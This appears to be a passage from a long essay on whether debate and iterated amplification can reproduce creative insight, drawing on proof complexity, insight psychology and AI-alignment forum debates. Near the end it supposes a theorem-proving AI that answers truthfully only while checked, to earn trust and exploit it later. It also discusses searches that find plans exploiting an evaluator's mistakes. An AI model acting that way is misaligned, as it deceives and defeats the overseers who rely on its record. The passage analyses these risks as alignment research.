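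Bob no longer has to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. If Alice splits the possible factors of the composite number into ten ranges and neither of them knows where a factor is, Bob can assign each range a small probability of containing one. Alice cannot reliably find an estimate that is badly wrong, so she gets very little reward.

The paper proves that, for any dishonest prover, some estimator with only moderately more computing power can keep her reward low. How much more it needs depends on the number of subclaims at each level. The bound contains the factor 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten, so it favours decompositions that split each claim into very few parts.

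An honest Alice is guaranteed a minimum reward only if her decomposition is stable. This means that if each subanswer has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the combined answer has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. The 2026 version of the paper corrects this condition, after three of its authors found an error in the original theorem. Suppose the question is whether most studies of a drug say that it works, and two thirds of them do. Then ρ is 4, so if the subanswer about each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the combined answer has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, however the errors are related.

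Mathematical proofs do badly by this standard. If a proof needs ten lemmas and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the proof can have a 10% chance of failing, so ρ is 10. Alice's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(*d*+1) for a tree with *d* levels. If each lemma depends on ten smaller ones for six levels, the full argument has a million pieces and the guarantee is one ten-millionth. The paper claims a saving over writing out the full argument when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims, but here both are ten. Bob can defeat a correct proof of this kind by doubting each lemma a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when the decomposition is unstable, and they would rather reject both.

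The protocol also relies on the final human judgement being right. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists systematic human error and debaters that withhold their best answers during training as open problems. Such withholding matters for research, where a correct but mediocre answer may be of little use.

The guarantee for an honest Alice also requires a single strategy, within her computing limits, that correctly answers the original question and every subquestion in the decomposition on nearly all inputs, so it covers problems she can already solve. Debate may still help train such a solver, because it can reward correct answers that people could not have judged unaided. But the theorems describe which strategies win once they are available, and give no upper limit on how long training would take to find one for an open problem.

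## Solutions that need a new representation

A solver's representation of a problem is how she describes it, and it determines what counts as a possible step. The mutilated chessboard puzzle shows how much can depend on the representation. The solver starts with a chessboard missing two diagonally opposite corner squares, which leaves 62 squares, and must work out whether 31 dominoes can cover them if each domino covers two squares that share an edge.

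The obvious way to start is to place dominoes. A domino could go in 108 places, and each step either fills one of them or rules it out. On a four-by-four board with two opposite corners missing, a solver can settle the question this way in about a minute. The square to the right of the missing top-left corner has to share a domino with the square on its right or the one below it. Either choice forces the position of every other domino until two squares remain that don't share an edge, so no covering exists.

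Bigger boards have far more dead ends. An intact chessboard has 12,988,816 domino coverings, so there are a great many ways to almost cover a board with missing corners.

The other approach uses the colours of the squares. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, say white, so removing them leaves 32 black squares and 30 white ones. Every domino covers one square of each colour. Thirty-one dominoes would therefore cover only 31 of the 32 black squares, so no covering exists. The same argument works on a board of any even size.

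Colour is not part of the puzzle's rules. On an ordinary chessboard the solver only has to notice the colours, but on a blank board she has to add them. Anyone can check the colouring argument in seconds once they have heard it.

### Why placing dominoes takes so long

A tree of assistants can place dominoes much as it set the engineer's switches. One copy looks for a covering with a domino in a certain place, and another looks for a covering without it. Each copy then picks another place and splits its search between two more copies in the same way, until two dominoes overlap or some square can no longer be covered.

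A theorem in *A Tough Nut for Tree Resolution* (Dantchev and Riis, 2000) implies that any tree of this kind is enormous on a large board. With 2*n* rows and 2*n* columns, its size grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of some fixed multiple of *n*, even with the best choice of the next place at every step.

Resolution, the method in the title, is a basic way of proving that a list of conditions contradicts itself. From "A or B" and "not A or C" it derives "B or C", and it continues until it reaches a contradiction. In tree resolution, a derived statement has to be derived again each time it is used. A tree of assistants repeats work in the same way when two copies unknowingly work through the same part of the board.

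Ordinary resolution lets a proof reuse whatever it has derived, but the proofs still have to grow exponentially with *n*. Dantchev and Riis (2001) showed this in *“Planar” tautologies, hard for Resolution*, which answered a conjecture that McCarthy had made 35 years earlier. Alekhnovich (2004) independently proved a somewhat weaker exponential bound in *Mutilated chessboard problem is exponentially hard for resolution*.

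The 2001 proof treats resolution as a game. An adversary falsely claims to have a covering, and a prover asks him about one possible domino at a time until his answers contradict each other. She may forget answers to save memory, but her strategy needs a move for every set of remembered answers she might face. The adversary can answer so that the contradiction could still be almost anywhere in a large region. To locate it, the prover has to surround a region whose border grows in proportion to *n* and remember a proportional number of answers along that border. The adversary can fill in the board in many ways, so the prover has to prepare for exponentially many combinations of answers.

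Cutting the board in half runs into the same difficulty. On an ordinary chessboard, up to eight dominoes can cross the middle line, one in each row, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible crossing patterns. Assistants can work on the two halves separately only after someone has chosen a pattern, and with 100 rows there are 2^100 to choose from. Shared choices like these also made splitting less useful in the earlier examples. Dantchev and Riis note that divide-and-conquer at best matches the exponential bound for the simplified tiling games in their proof.

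The growth is already severe on fairly small boards. Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026), in *Apply All, Prove Once*, report that Kissat, a modern program for this kind of problem, wrote a proof with over 65 million clauses for a 20 × 20 board. (A clause is one of the "or" statements.)

### Counting colours, one column at a time

Much shorter proofs exist in extended resolution, which lets a proof introduce new variables defined in terms of the old ones. Bryant and colleagues used such variables to write proofs about chessboards with two white corners missing. These proofs count crossing dominoes without recording their exact pattern.

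1. The left column has four black squares and three white ones. A vertical domino covers one of each. So the dominoes that stick out into the second column must start from one more black square than white.
2. In the second column, those same dominoes cover one more white square than black. The column has four of each, so the dominoes that continue into the third column must again start from one more black square than white. The same holds for every column up to the seventh.
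3. The dominoes that enter the last column therefore cover one more white square than black. That column has three white squares and four black ones, so two more black squares than white remain for vertical dominoes, which is impossible.

The puzzle splits well into small subtasks once someone has thought of counting colours. Each subtask deals with one column and one number, and an assistant could check it without knowing what the puzzle is about. The neighbouring assistant needs only the difference, such as "one more black than white", instead of one of 256 patterns. The computer proofs record only the remainder of this difference after division by three, which is enough to produce the contradiction.

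All the earlier methods in the comparison needed more than a million clauses for boards of 50 × 50 and above. The column-by-column proofs reached 140 × 140 before passing a million clauses. Bryant and colleagues then raised that limit to 318 × 318 by dividing the board into strips, proving a single statement about how the count passes through a strip, and applying it to each strip of the same width. On a 1,000 × 1,000 board, a further refinement made the proof less than a ninth the size of the version without reusable statements.

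People designed these proofs. Bryant and colleagues chose the counters and the strips, and they leave it to future research to make a solver find useful statements of this kind by itself. Giving a solver a richer language isn't enough. The program in Bryant and Heule's *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) could already write extended-resolution proofs, and a short proof for the chessboard exists in that language, but straightforward ways of running the program didn't find it and still scaled exponentially.

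Other researchers found a short argument that uses symmetry instead of colour. A proof can then skip some arrangements because equivalent ones remain. A program can compute this argument much more easily than the colouring argument. A tree of assistants wouldn't have to rediscover the idea that people find elegant, as long as it found one that made the search short enough.

### Lemmas that are not parts of the problem

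Logicians have a general version of this result. A lemma is a statement that someone proves once and then uses to prove something else. In formal logic, the step that uses it is called a cut. If a lemma A follows from the assumptions, and the conclusion follows from A, then the conclusion follows from the assumptions, and A no longer appears in the result.

Gerhard Gentzen proved that cuts are never necessary in standard logic. Carbone and Semmes explain in *Making proofs without Modus Ponens* that a mechanical procedure can turn any proof with cuts into one without them. The new proof has the subformula property, meaning that every statement in it is part of the statement it proves. A solver working backwards from the conclusion can then get every subtask by taking the conclusion apart, without inventing anything.

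Proofs without cuts can be much longer than proofs with them. Carbone and Semmes give the example of the pigeonhole principle, which says that if *n* + 1 balls go into *n* boxes, some box gets at least two. When the principle is written out separately for each *n*, with one variable for each pair of ball and box, proofs with cuts need only a polynomial number of symbols, while proofs without cuts need exponentially many.

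A good lemma here reduces the problem by one ball and one box. Suppose five balls could fit into four boxes with no two sharing. Take out ball 5. If another ball is in box 4, move it to the box that ball 5 has just left. Now four balls fit into three boxes with no two sharing. Repeating this gives three balls in two boxes and then two balls in one box, which is impossible without sharing. Each step is easy once the solver has defined the smaller arrangements, which are not part of the original statement.

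The gap can be far larger for statements with "for all" and "there exists", where the proof without cuts may be longer by a stack of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on). A stack of four twos is 65,536, and a stack of five has 19,729 digits. Buss (2012), in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*, showed that the height of the stack can come within a constant of how deeply the logical symbols are nested in the original proof's formulas. George Boolos (1984), in *Don't eliminate cut*, gave an inference whose proof takes about a page with cuts, but nobody could write out the proof without them in the lifetime of the universe.

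Lemmas save so much work because a proof can apply the same lemma many times to different things. The strips of the chessboard are a simple case. Giving a search program a fact that it has trouble deriving also saves work. Bryant and colleagues used the puzzle of colouring a 10 × 10 board with ten colours so that no two squares a queen's move apart have the same colour. The ten squares in a row all need different colours, so every row must contain every colour. A person sees this at once, but the rules only specify which pairs of squares must differ, and the program could not easily infer that every colour must appear in each row. It failed to settle the puzzle in an hour. After Bryant and colleagues added this fact for the rows, columns and two long diagonals, the program proved in 12.5 seconds that no such colouring exists.

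These results mean that in top-down decomposition, the useful subtask may not be a part of the problem. If every subquestion has to be a piece of the question above it, some problems with short solutions will need an enormous tree of subquestions. A manager who hands out the chapters of a lease decomposes the work this way. That probably works for many leases, but the same method would take exponential work on the pigeonhole principle.

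The theorems don't rule out a tree of assistants proposing the right lemma, because they concern how long a proof must be under certain rules, not how long a solver needs to think of a lemma when the rules allow one. A person in HCH may ask anything, including "What stays the same whenever someone adds a domino?" or "Is there a smaller version of this problem that would have to be possible too?" The tree could even list every possible lemma, but without a heuristic for choosing among them, the list would be as useless as any other exhaustive search.

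Programs can sometimes produce lemmas mechanically. *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (Hetzl, Leitsch and colleagues, 2014) describes an algorithm that reverses Gentzen's procedure. It takes a proof without cuts, finds a compressed description of the terms in it, works out lemmas that would achieve that compression, and builds a new proof around them. The new proof can be exponentially shorter, which is good evidence that finding a lemma need not take sudden insight. But the algorithm has to start with the long proof, and on a hard problem that proof is impractical to produce. The method would be more useful if lemmas from small cases, where the long proof is feasible, also worked on large ones.

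A system can also state many lemmas without finding good ones. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared formal proofs from 96 projects in OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with proofs in mathlib, the main library for the proof checker Lean. Intermediate claims made 40% of the AI-written proofs larger, compared with 13% of the mathlib proofs. Aryal also calculated how much shorter each proof could be if it proved every repeated piece only once. The AI-written proofs achieved 31% of the possible reduction, while the mathlib proofs achieved 73%. Among proofs that called no automated tools, the gap was smaller, at 55% compared with 86%. These figures describe only finished proofs, and a claim that makes a proof longer may still have helped the system find that proof. The results suggest that current systems can prove theorems without lemmas that shorten the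 proofs, although those proofs may be harder to reuse.

### How people find the new idea

Psychologists have tried to observe the change of representation as it happens. Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon did this with the mutilated chessboard in 1990. They gave each person one of four boards: a blank one, one with coloured squares, one with the words "black" and "pink" in alternate squares, or one with "bread" and "butter" instead. The question and its answer were the same for every board. People with the blank board had the most trouble, and people with "bread" and "butter" did best.

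We would expect this if the hard part is noticing that the squares come in two kinds. "Bread" and "butter" also make people think of pairs, and the words are so out of place on a chessboard that a solver is likely to wonder why they are there. The labels change which features of the board a person considers, though they don't prove anything themselves. The rest of the argument is short.

Kaplan and Simon concluded that people search for a new representation much as they search for a move. One heuristic they described is to look for what stays the same across failed attempts. On the chessboard, placing 30 dominoes always leaves two squares of the same colour, and someone who notices this is close to the solution. A person in a tree could delegate this heuristic by asking several copies to place as many dominoes as they can and another to look for what the leftover squares have in common. None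 of the copies would need to know the colouring argument beforehand, but their reports would have to include the right feature, which here is colour. If the reports gave only the positions of the leftover squares on a blank board, the copy comparing them would have to work out the pattern herself.

In 1987 Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe studied whether people can tell that they are getting closer to solving a problem. Every 15 seconds, they asked participants to rate how "warm" they felt, meaning how near to a solution. The ratings tended to rise as people worked on algebra problems, but on insight problems they mostly stayed low until shortly before the answer and then jumped.

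A solver who can't feel herself getting closer lacks feedback like the clicks that helped Simon's thief open the safe one dial at a time, and she can't tell a supervisor which half-finished ideas deserve more work. But the ratings measure only what people can report. They may have made gradual progress without noticing, and a program or another person might have been able to detect it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about introspection than about how the brain reaches the answer.

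Günther Knoblich and colleagues tested a more specific theory in 1999, using sums written in Roman numerals made of matchsticks. Each sum is wrong, and the player has to correct it by moving one stick.

- IV = III + III becomes VI = III + III. The player has to accept that she can change a number.
- IV = III − I becomes IV − III = I. She has to accept that she can change the minus and equals signs.
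- III = III + III becomes III = III = III. She has to accept an equation that calculates nothing.
- XI = III + III becomes VI = III + III. She has to see the X as two separate sticks and turn it into a V.

Representation change theory attributes the difficulty to what people learned in school. A solver groups the sticks into chunks, such as a whole numeral or a plus sign, and assumes constraints that the puzzle never stated. When she gets stuck, she can drop a constraint or split a chunk, which allows moves she had not considered. As the theory predicted, people did well on the first kind of sum and much worse on the third. The X was also hard to break up, perhaps because neither of its sticks means anything as part of a numeral.

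In this theory, insight is a restructuring of the problem, and the answer can come quickly afterwards because only a move or two remains. The theory also explains why one person needs insight to solve a problem and another doesn't. Michael Öllinger and colleagues, who later extended the theory, argue that people can solve any of these problems without insight if they start from a suitable representation and have the right heuristics.

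### Restructuring or ordinary search

Thomas Ormerod, James MacGregor and others offer a rival account that places more emphasis on search. They propose that people choose the move that seems to make the most progress, and look for a new kind of move only when no available move makes enough progress.

One example is the nine-dot problem, in which a player has to draw four connected straight lines through a three-by-three square of dots without lifting the pen. Usually only 5% to 10% of people solve it. The solution needs lines that extend beyond the square, and an older explanation for the difficulty is that people assume they must stay inside. In the progress account, a player compares the number of dots left with the number of lines left. Her first line crosses out three dots, which leaves six dots for three lines. The second crosses out two more, which leaves four for two lines, and the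 third leaves two for one line. She needs about two dots per line throughout, so she seems to be on course until the last line crosses out only one of the two remaining dots. Many other sequences inside the square fail equally late, so she can spend a long time on them before she has any reason to try something different.

When she does run out, she looks at how her best attempts differed, for instance in the length or angle of their lines, and varies those features further. Eventually she draws a line long enough to go outside the square. She gets the new idea from her failed attempts, so she needs no separate mechanism for dropping a constraint.

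Matchstick sums offer some support. Ormerod and MacGregor found that only 12% of people solved II = II + II, where the answer is II = II = II, but 62% solved II = LI − II, which has the same answer. The L stands for 50, so a player who wants the two sides to match has an obvious reason to take a stick from it. If people failed mainly because they disliked equations that calculate nothing, the second sum should have been about as hard as the first.

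Researchers who favour this account also studied a sliding puzzle about getting a taxi out of a crowded car park. An earlier study had suggested that people fail because they assume a taxi can't move until its exit is clear, which they might have learned as passengers. The researchers gave the puzzle to 192 students, some of whom saw coloured tiles instead of cars. Using tiles made no difference to how many students solved it or how quickly, so the difficulty probably doesn't come from a belief about taxis.

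In another of their experiments, 128 students had to rearrange eight coins by moving two of them, so that each coin touched exactly three others. The solution requires stacking coins, which people rarely consider. In the starting arrangement, one coin lay on top of another, flat for half the students and tilted for the other half. Both versions showed that coins can be stacked, but the tilted coin helped much more. The researchers argue that it also showed people which coin to move first. A defender of restructuring could reply that the tilted coin helped because it was easier to notice, so this result doesn't settle the dispute.

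Both accounts describe a solver who tries ordinary moves, gets stuck, and then considers moves that she had left out. They disagree about whether general rules for comparing attempts are enough to explain this change, or whether she has to overcome particular assumptions. The first possibility is more promising for decomposition, because a person can give the instruction "find what your best attempts had in common and change it" to someone who doesn't know the answer. If the second is right, the solver can still ask "Which rules am I assuming that nobody stated?", although she may not recognise her own assumptions when she tries to list them.

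None of these experiments closely resembles research. The puzzles require almost no knowledge, most take a few minutes, and the experimenter knows that a solution exists. In an open problem, a solver who gets stuck often can't tell whether she needs a new representation or just more work within the old one.

### How hard is restructuring?

Having to search for a representation as well as a solution might seem to make the search unmanageable. Wareham (2017) analysed this search in *The Roles of Internal Representation and Processing in Problem Solving Involving Insight*, using the extended version of representation change theory. In his model, a solver starts with a problem, a list of possible moves, a list of constraints and a grouping into chunks. The solver may drop up to *k*C constraints, split up to *k*D chunks and then make up to *k*S moves. The task is to find a sequence that reaches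 the goal, or to report that none exists.

Wareham proved that no program can always do this in polynomial time, assuming P does not equal NP. This holds even when *k*C and *k*D are both zero, so the solver needs no restructuring, because the ordinary search for moves is already intractable.

Restructuring may add relatively little to the work of solving a problem. Suppose a puzzle has ten constraints that a solver could drop, and once she has settled on a representation she needs three moves with 20 options each. There are 2^10 = 1,024 sets of constraints to drop and 20^3 = 8,000 sequences of moves, so she has about 8 million combinations to try, which a computer can do quickly. If the solution takes 30 moves, there are about 10^39 sequences for each representation. Trying every representation multiplies the work by 1,024, but the search was already infeasible with just one. A good representation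 can also shorten the solution from 30 moves to three, and then searching through all the representations takes far less work than looking for the 30-move solution in the original one.

Wareham also checked which limits would make the task manageable. He asked whether a program's running time could grow exponentially only with a few quantities that stay small, and polynomially with everything else. A running time of 2^*k* × *n*, for example, is fine for a large *n* as long as *k* is about ten. Psychologists had suggested that insight problems are easier when the solver has to drop fewer constraints, or when there are fewer constraints in total. Neither limit is enough to make the task manageable, even in combination with several others. Wareham had already reached the same conclusion about both in an earlier, shorter analysis, *What Can (and Can’t) Make Problem Solving by Insight Possible?*

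Wareham also shows that the search can remain intractable when the list of available moves is long, even if the problem is small, has few constraints and chunks, and has a short solution. This is particularly discouraging for research, because a mathematician has a very long list of available moves. The task becomes manageable if five quantities are all small: the number of constraints, the number of chunks to split, the number of moves in the solution, the number of places where a move applies at any point, and the number of chunks in use at once. Matchstick sums probably meet these conditions, but Wareham points out that psychologists would have to measure whether the quantities are small in the problems people solve.

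These are worst-case results about a solver who must always be right. People are often wrong and give up on most hard problems, so they may need only heuristics that work on the cases they usually meet. Wareham adds that, under standard assumptions, no fast randomized program can be right at least two thirds of the time on every input.

The model also defines a new representation fairly narrowly. Its solver can drop a constraint from a list or split a chunk into smaller chunks that are already available. This is enough for the matchstick problems, where everything she needs is in front of her. On a blank chessboard she has to add the two colours herself, because dropping a constraint or splitting a chunk would not produce them. There is no obvious limit to what she might add, and Wareham's results don't cover how hard it is to find the right addition.

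## Heuristics that people use but cannot describe

People do sometimes come up with the right addition to a problem, and something must guide them to it. The commenter who asked about creative insight in 2018 doubted that people can see much of what guides them, which leads to this argument:

1. Some of the work that people want from advanced AI needs creative insight.
2. A person has insights because learned heuristics steer her through a search space that she could never search exhaustively.
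3. She mostly can't observe these heuristics at work.
4. She can only put into a subtask what she can describe.
5. So the subtasks leave her heuristics out, and a tree of assistants has to do the exhaustive search that she avoids.

The commenter later restated this as a problem about competition. An AI trained by reinforcement learning will presumably match people some day, even at problems that need creative insight, without anyone having to describe a heuristic to it. The commenter was unsure how an amplified person could keep up.

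### Exploring part of the tree

Christiano answered that if a reinforcement learner can learn to be creative, so can a system built by amplification. He said the exponential search could take place inside the amplification step. The commenter objected that this step would then be exponentially slow, and Christiano pointed to AlphaZero, which faces the same difficulty.

AlphaZero uses a neural network to estimate which moves are good in a board game position and who will win. To choose a move, the program searches a small part of the tree of possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate the positions where it stops. The developers then train the network to predict the results of these searches directly, and the next searches use the improved network. Suppose each search covers four moves. Once the network can predict the result of such a search, a new four-move search that uses its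 estimates takes account of about eight moves, and another round makes it twelve. The estimates are imperfect, so the real gain is smaller, but the program never has to search twelve moves ahead.

AlphaZero learned to recognise promising positions without being told what they look like. If this carries over to amplification, the tree of subtasks doesn't need the person's own heuristics, because training can produce others that work just as well.

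Board games may be an unusually easy case. Another participant in the discussion under *Prize for probable problems* concluded that the role of the human supervisor is filled in AlphaZero by a fixed calculation of who has won. This calculation uses the whole board, never makes a mistake, and can't be influenced by the program. A person judging a research plan has none of these advantages. The participant suggested removing them from AlphaZero one at a time to see whether its training becomes unstable.

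### Learning from shorter strings

William Saunders, who posts as William_S, replied that training in rounds might avoid the exponential cost if the model learned on small problems first.

Suppose the task is to find a string of zeros and ones that passes some test. In the first round, the amplified system works through many practice problems by searching all strings of 20 digits, about a million per problem. The developers train a model on the results, and it learns to rule out one of the two options at every second digit. Searching 20 digits then takes only 2^10 = 1,024 trials, and searching 40 digits takes about a million instead of 1.1 trillion. That is as many as the first round needed for 20 digits, so the next round can practise on strings of 40 digits and perhaps learn to rule out more.

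The commenter replied with an example in which the model learns something useful about short strings that doesn't help with longer ones. Let *F* be a program that checks whether *s* solves a problem *t*, where both are strings of zeros and ones. After practising on 20-digit solutions, the model has learned that the first digit of *s* is almost always the parity of *t* (1 if *t* contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise). This roughly halves its search, from 2^20 strings to 2^19.

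Then the model gets a problem whose solution has 21 digits. It asks one copy of itself for a solution that starts with 0 and another for one that starts with 1. Both questions already fix the first digit, so the parity rule can't help with the remaining 20. Each copy searches 2^20 strings, and together they search all 2^21. The model at the top could have used the rule to choose which half to try first, but it can't look inside itself to find the rule.

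Saunders proposed a repair in which the model at the top, before each split, also estimates how likely the search on each partial solution is to return a complete one. The model can learn to do this from which beginnings led to a solution in earlier searches. If *t* has an odd number of ones, the model will rate "starts with 1" far above "starts with 0", and the tree will search that half first. This saves work on average, though in the worst case the tree still has to search both halves.

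A hint about one digit cuts the search only by about half, but hints about every digit would cut it much more. If the model picked the right digit 95% of the time at each of the 21 points, and its errors were unrelated, the first string it tried would be correct about a third of the time.

The repair works without anyone describing the parity rule, since the model only has to report a number. People can often report a judgment without explaining it too. A chess player may be sure that a position is good for White and unable to say why. So a person can delegate some things she can't describe, by asking a copy with the same hunches for its judgment. A supervisor can't check the reasoning behind such an answer, but she can check how often similar answers have been right.

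### Heuristics of other kinds

The commenter objected that the repair assumes the heuristic has a certain form and that the designers know the form in advance. A model might instead have learned to run some algorithm *G* on *t* to produce a list of complete guesses, and to check them in order, without judging the beginnings of strings.

Saunders gave two replies. The first was that a model doesn't need to carry over every heuristic, only enough to make each round's longer search feasible. A few general questions, such as how promising a partial solution is, might capture some of the value of other heuristics. For example, if 80 of the 100 guesses from *G* start with 1, a model that can run *G* has a good reason to try 1 first. Saunders compared this to AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, which began by learning to predict human experts' moves. It didn't learn everything the experts knew, but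 it learned enough to guide a search that played better than they did.

His second reply was that a model that can run *G* on short problems may also be able to run it on longer ones. He conceded that the simple methods of the time were bad at this kind of generalisation. There might therefore be a range of problems that an ordinary AI system could solve directly but a safely amplified one could not. He wasn't sure that his replies fixed the problem entirely, and suggested looking for an example in which heuristics from small problems fail on large ones. The example would have to be a problem people can solve, which rules out finding a string that a cryptographic function turns into a given value.

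The mutilated chessboard may be such an example. A model that practised on small boards would soon learn that no partial covering leads to a complete one. Its estimates would be correct on boards of every size, but they would not help it prove that a covering is impossible. A solver uses such estimates to choose which branch to search first, and the order makes no difference when every branch fails. To benefit from estimates, the model would have to search for arguments instead of coverings, and estimate how likely each idea is to lead to a proof. Somebody, or an earlier round of training, would first have to make that change.

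### What Christiano was trying to match

Christiano accepted that amplification might fail on some problems, because he only wanted it to match particular learning algorithms. If a reinforcement learner couldn't solve a task, he didn't need amplification to solve it either.

The commenter found this limit hard to define, because a strong reinforcement learner might learn to do symbolic reasoning or to run any other kind of AI, so competing with it could mean competing with every kind of AI. Christiano distinguished what the learning algorithm does from what the trained system later decides to do, and he only needed a safe version of the learning algorithm. If an aligned system later has to build a new AI, it faces the same dangers as a trustworthy person building one, which he considered a separate problem.

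He also left out systems that learn by copying human experts. That is a large exclusion for a question about insight, because copying experts is the most direct way to get their unexplained hunches into a machine. It is even larger now than in 2018, since language models are first trained to predict text that people wrote.

Christiano's worry about insight was the search itself, because a search for the solution that an evaluator likes best can turn up one that exploits the evaluator's mistakes. Suppose that one in a billion possible plans is harmful but gets a perfect score from the evaluator, while the best of the other plans score slightly lower. A person who considers a thousand plans will almost certainly not encounter a harmful one, but a search through a trillion plans will find about a thousand of them and rank them first.

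Saunders described human creativity as fairly safe because people's heuristics guide them towards useful and harmless solutions, and because people can't search very far, so they either find something acceptable or give up. An amplified search that replaces the heuristics with computing power loses both protections. Saunders suggested using the heuristics that people can describe and limiting the search, though this would make the solutions somewhat worse. The commenter doubted that such a system could compete with one that builds its own heuristics, for instance by learning in a series of increasingly complex virtual worlds.

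This danger depends on how easily the verifier can be fooled. A program that checks formal proofs is very hard to fool, so a wide search for proofs is much safer than a wide search for research plans or policies. Christiano thought amplification might help by making the evaluator far larger than the search that might fool it, but whether the evaluator could be made secure enough was an open question.

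### How large should a subtask be?

Larger subtasks would keep more of a person's hunches in the system. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who discussed these proposals with Christiano at length, gave the example of translation in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), which won the largest award in Christiano's contest. He pointed out that if people break the translation of a sentence into smaller pieces, the system loses access to everything a translator knows about translating sentences.

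A translator might recognise an idiom in any sentence she reads, but she couldn't write down a complete set of rules for spotting one. If she knows the story, she can tell at once whether "She let him have it" means that the woman gave something away or lost her temper. Helpers who each translate one word can't tell, and someone who sees only their answers may not notice that the sentence is ambiguous.

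So the system does better if the translator sees the whole sentence and its context, although the supervisor then can't check how she reached her answer. A longer text is also more likely to contain something that misleads her, and a model that imitates her may copy the mistake. Wei Dai applied the same argument to corrigibility, meaning an AI's disposition to stay open to correction and under its users' control. A person uses her sense of what the user would want when she reads a request and breaks it into smaller tasks. If that step is itself divided among several people, each may see too little of the request to apply that judgement.

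The commenter who had asked about insight concluded that iterated amplification can, at best, be aligned if people break tasks down far enough or perform as well as other AI if they don't, but not both. Christiano replied that people are simply a data source that may be harmful to learn from, and that every such source needs its own solution. For translation, that would mean studying the psychology of translators. He didn't consider this an especially important problem. His reply fits his limit on scope, but it doesn't resolve the dilemma for anyone who wants to use the experts' hunches.

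Scientific research seems to need even larger pieces than translation. Another critic of Christiano's approach imagined a scientist who spends a week catching up on a project and then has no time left to move it forward. Each of her replacements does the same. The critic thought the most interesting problems involve this kind of accumulated understanding, which nobody can compress into a short message.

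Christiano answered that many workers could each hold part of the understanding. He asked for an example from modern science of understanding that could not be divided among short-lived workers. In an earlier discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested calculus, but Christiano argued that anything people can formalise can be distributed, because each worker can apply a few of the formal rules. Intuition is then only a faster way to reach a conclusion that people could reach slowly by following the rules. Distillation is supposed to learn this kind of shortcut.

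Christiano's argument works well for calculus as textbooks present it, but it doesn't cover how calculus was discovered. Mathematicians used calculus for more than a century before anyone gave it a rigorous foundation, so the people who discovered it didn't have the formal rules that Christiano's workers would share.

### Ramanujan's continued fraction

The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is the standard hard case for factored cognition. In a well-known story, his friend Mahalanobis gave him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to *n*. The numbers to the left of house *x* add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. The puzzle is to find *n* and *x*, given that *n* is between 50 and 500. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said that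 as soon as he heard the problem, he knew the answer was a continued fraction. He asked himself which one, and the answer came to mind.

A tree of assistants could easily find the answer that Mahalanobis wanted. The numbers to the left of house *x* add up to *x*(*x* − 1)/2, and those to its right add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2 − *x*(*x* + 1)/2. The two are equal when

*x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

*n* has only 451 possible values, and a helper can check each one by testing whether the right-hand side is a perfect square. This works for *n* = 288, where the right-hand side is 41,616, or 204². The house numbers on either side of house 204 add up to 20,706 per side.

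The general solution requires another idea. Setting *X* = 2*n* + 1 and *Y* = 2*x* turns the equation into *X*² − 2*Y*² = 1, a Pell equation. Its solutions come from the continued fraction for the square root of 2, whose approximations are 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. Every second one, starting with 3/2, solves the equation, and 577/408 gives *n* = 288 and *x* = 204. A person who knows about Pell equations could find all this in steps they can report, so the story is weaker evidence against decomposition than it first seems.

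Ramanujan also compiled nearly 3,900 results, many of them new, and it is much less clear what the steps to these would have been. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu used them to challenge Christiano's hope that HCH would "epistemically dominate" an AI system. Roughly, this means that HCH would know everything the AI knows, so the AI couldn't use its knowledge to fool its supervisor. Zhu imagined an AI theorem-prover that reasons as Ramanujan did, and saw no reason to think that explicit, verbal reasoning could reproduce its intuitions.

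Zhu thought verbal reasoning was enough to verify Ramanujan's results. Later mathematicians have proved nearly all of his claims step by step, without his gift. But as far as Zhu knew, none of these mathematicians had reasoned as Ramanujan did, even though they had his notebooks to study. If people who could read the answers couldn't learn to produce new ones his way, a tree of people who start without the answers has an even harder task.

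Christiano responded that a supervisor may rely on an intuition simply because it works. If the theorem-prover's guesses keep turning out to be true, a person in the tree can ask about its record and trust its next guess without having to reproduce the intuition, even if nobody can prove that guess yet.

The supervisor has more to worry about if the prover's internal reasoning involves facts that never show up in its guesses. Suppose mathematicians have checked 1,000 of its guesses and found them all true. The prover might output true statements in general, or it might output them whenever people can check, in order to earn their trust and exploit it later. Both explanations predict the same 1,000 successes, so she can't use the record to tell them apart. Unless she understands what is going on inside the prover, her only reason to favor the first is that it seemed more likely to begin with.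 Christiano thought cases like this were the ones where HCH had to know what the prover knows.

Wei Dai guessed that HCH would have to reverse engineer the prover, work out why it succeeds, and then reason in the same way. He thought this seemed possible but saw no reason to assume it would be quick. The algorithms could be opaque and convoluted, and understanding them might require new theory, such as an account of how confident to be in a mathematical statement before it is proved. The computation required could then grow faster than linearly with the prover's own computation, or even faster than any polynomial. If a prover took a billion steps and understanding it took the square of that, the supervisor would need a billion billion steps.

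A reader suggested a weaker standard for one of Christiano's applications. The supervisor would reject any computation that she can't understand within a fixed multiple of its running time. This limits how long oversight takes, but she could end up rejecting a new Ramanujan.

These replies change the role of decomposition. Christiano's response has a trained model supply the new idea and uses the decomposition tree to decide whether to trust it. This is easiest in mathematics, where someone may later find a proof. In fields where people can't confirm a guess for years, it is harder for a model to build a good track record, so trust depends more on understanding the model.

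### The step inside each person

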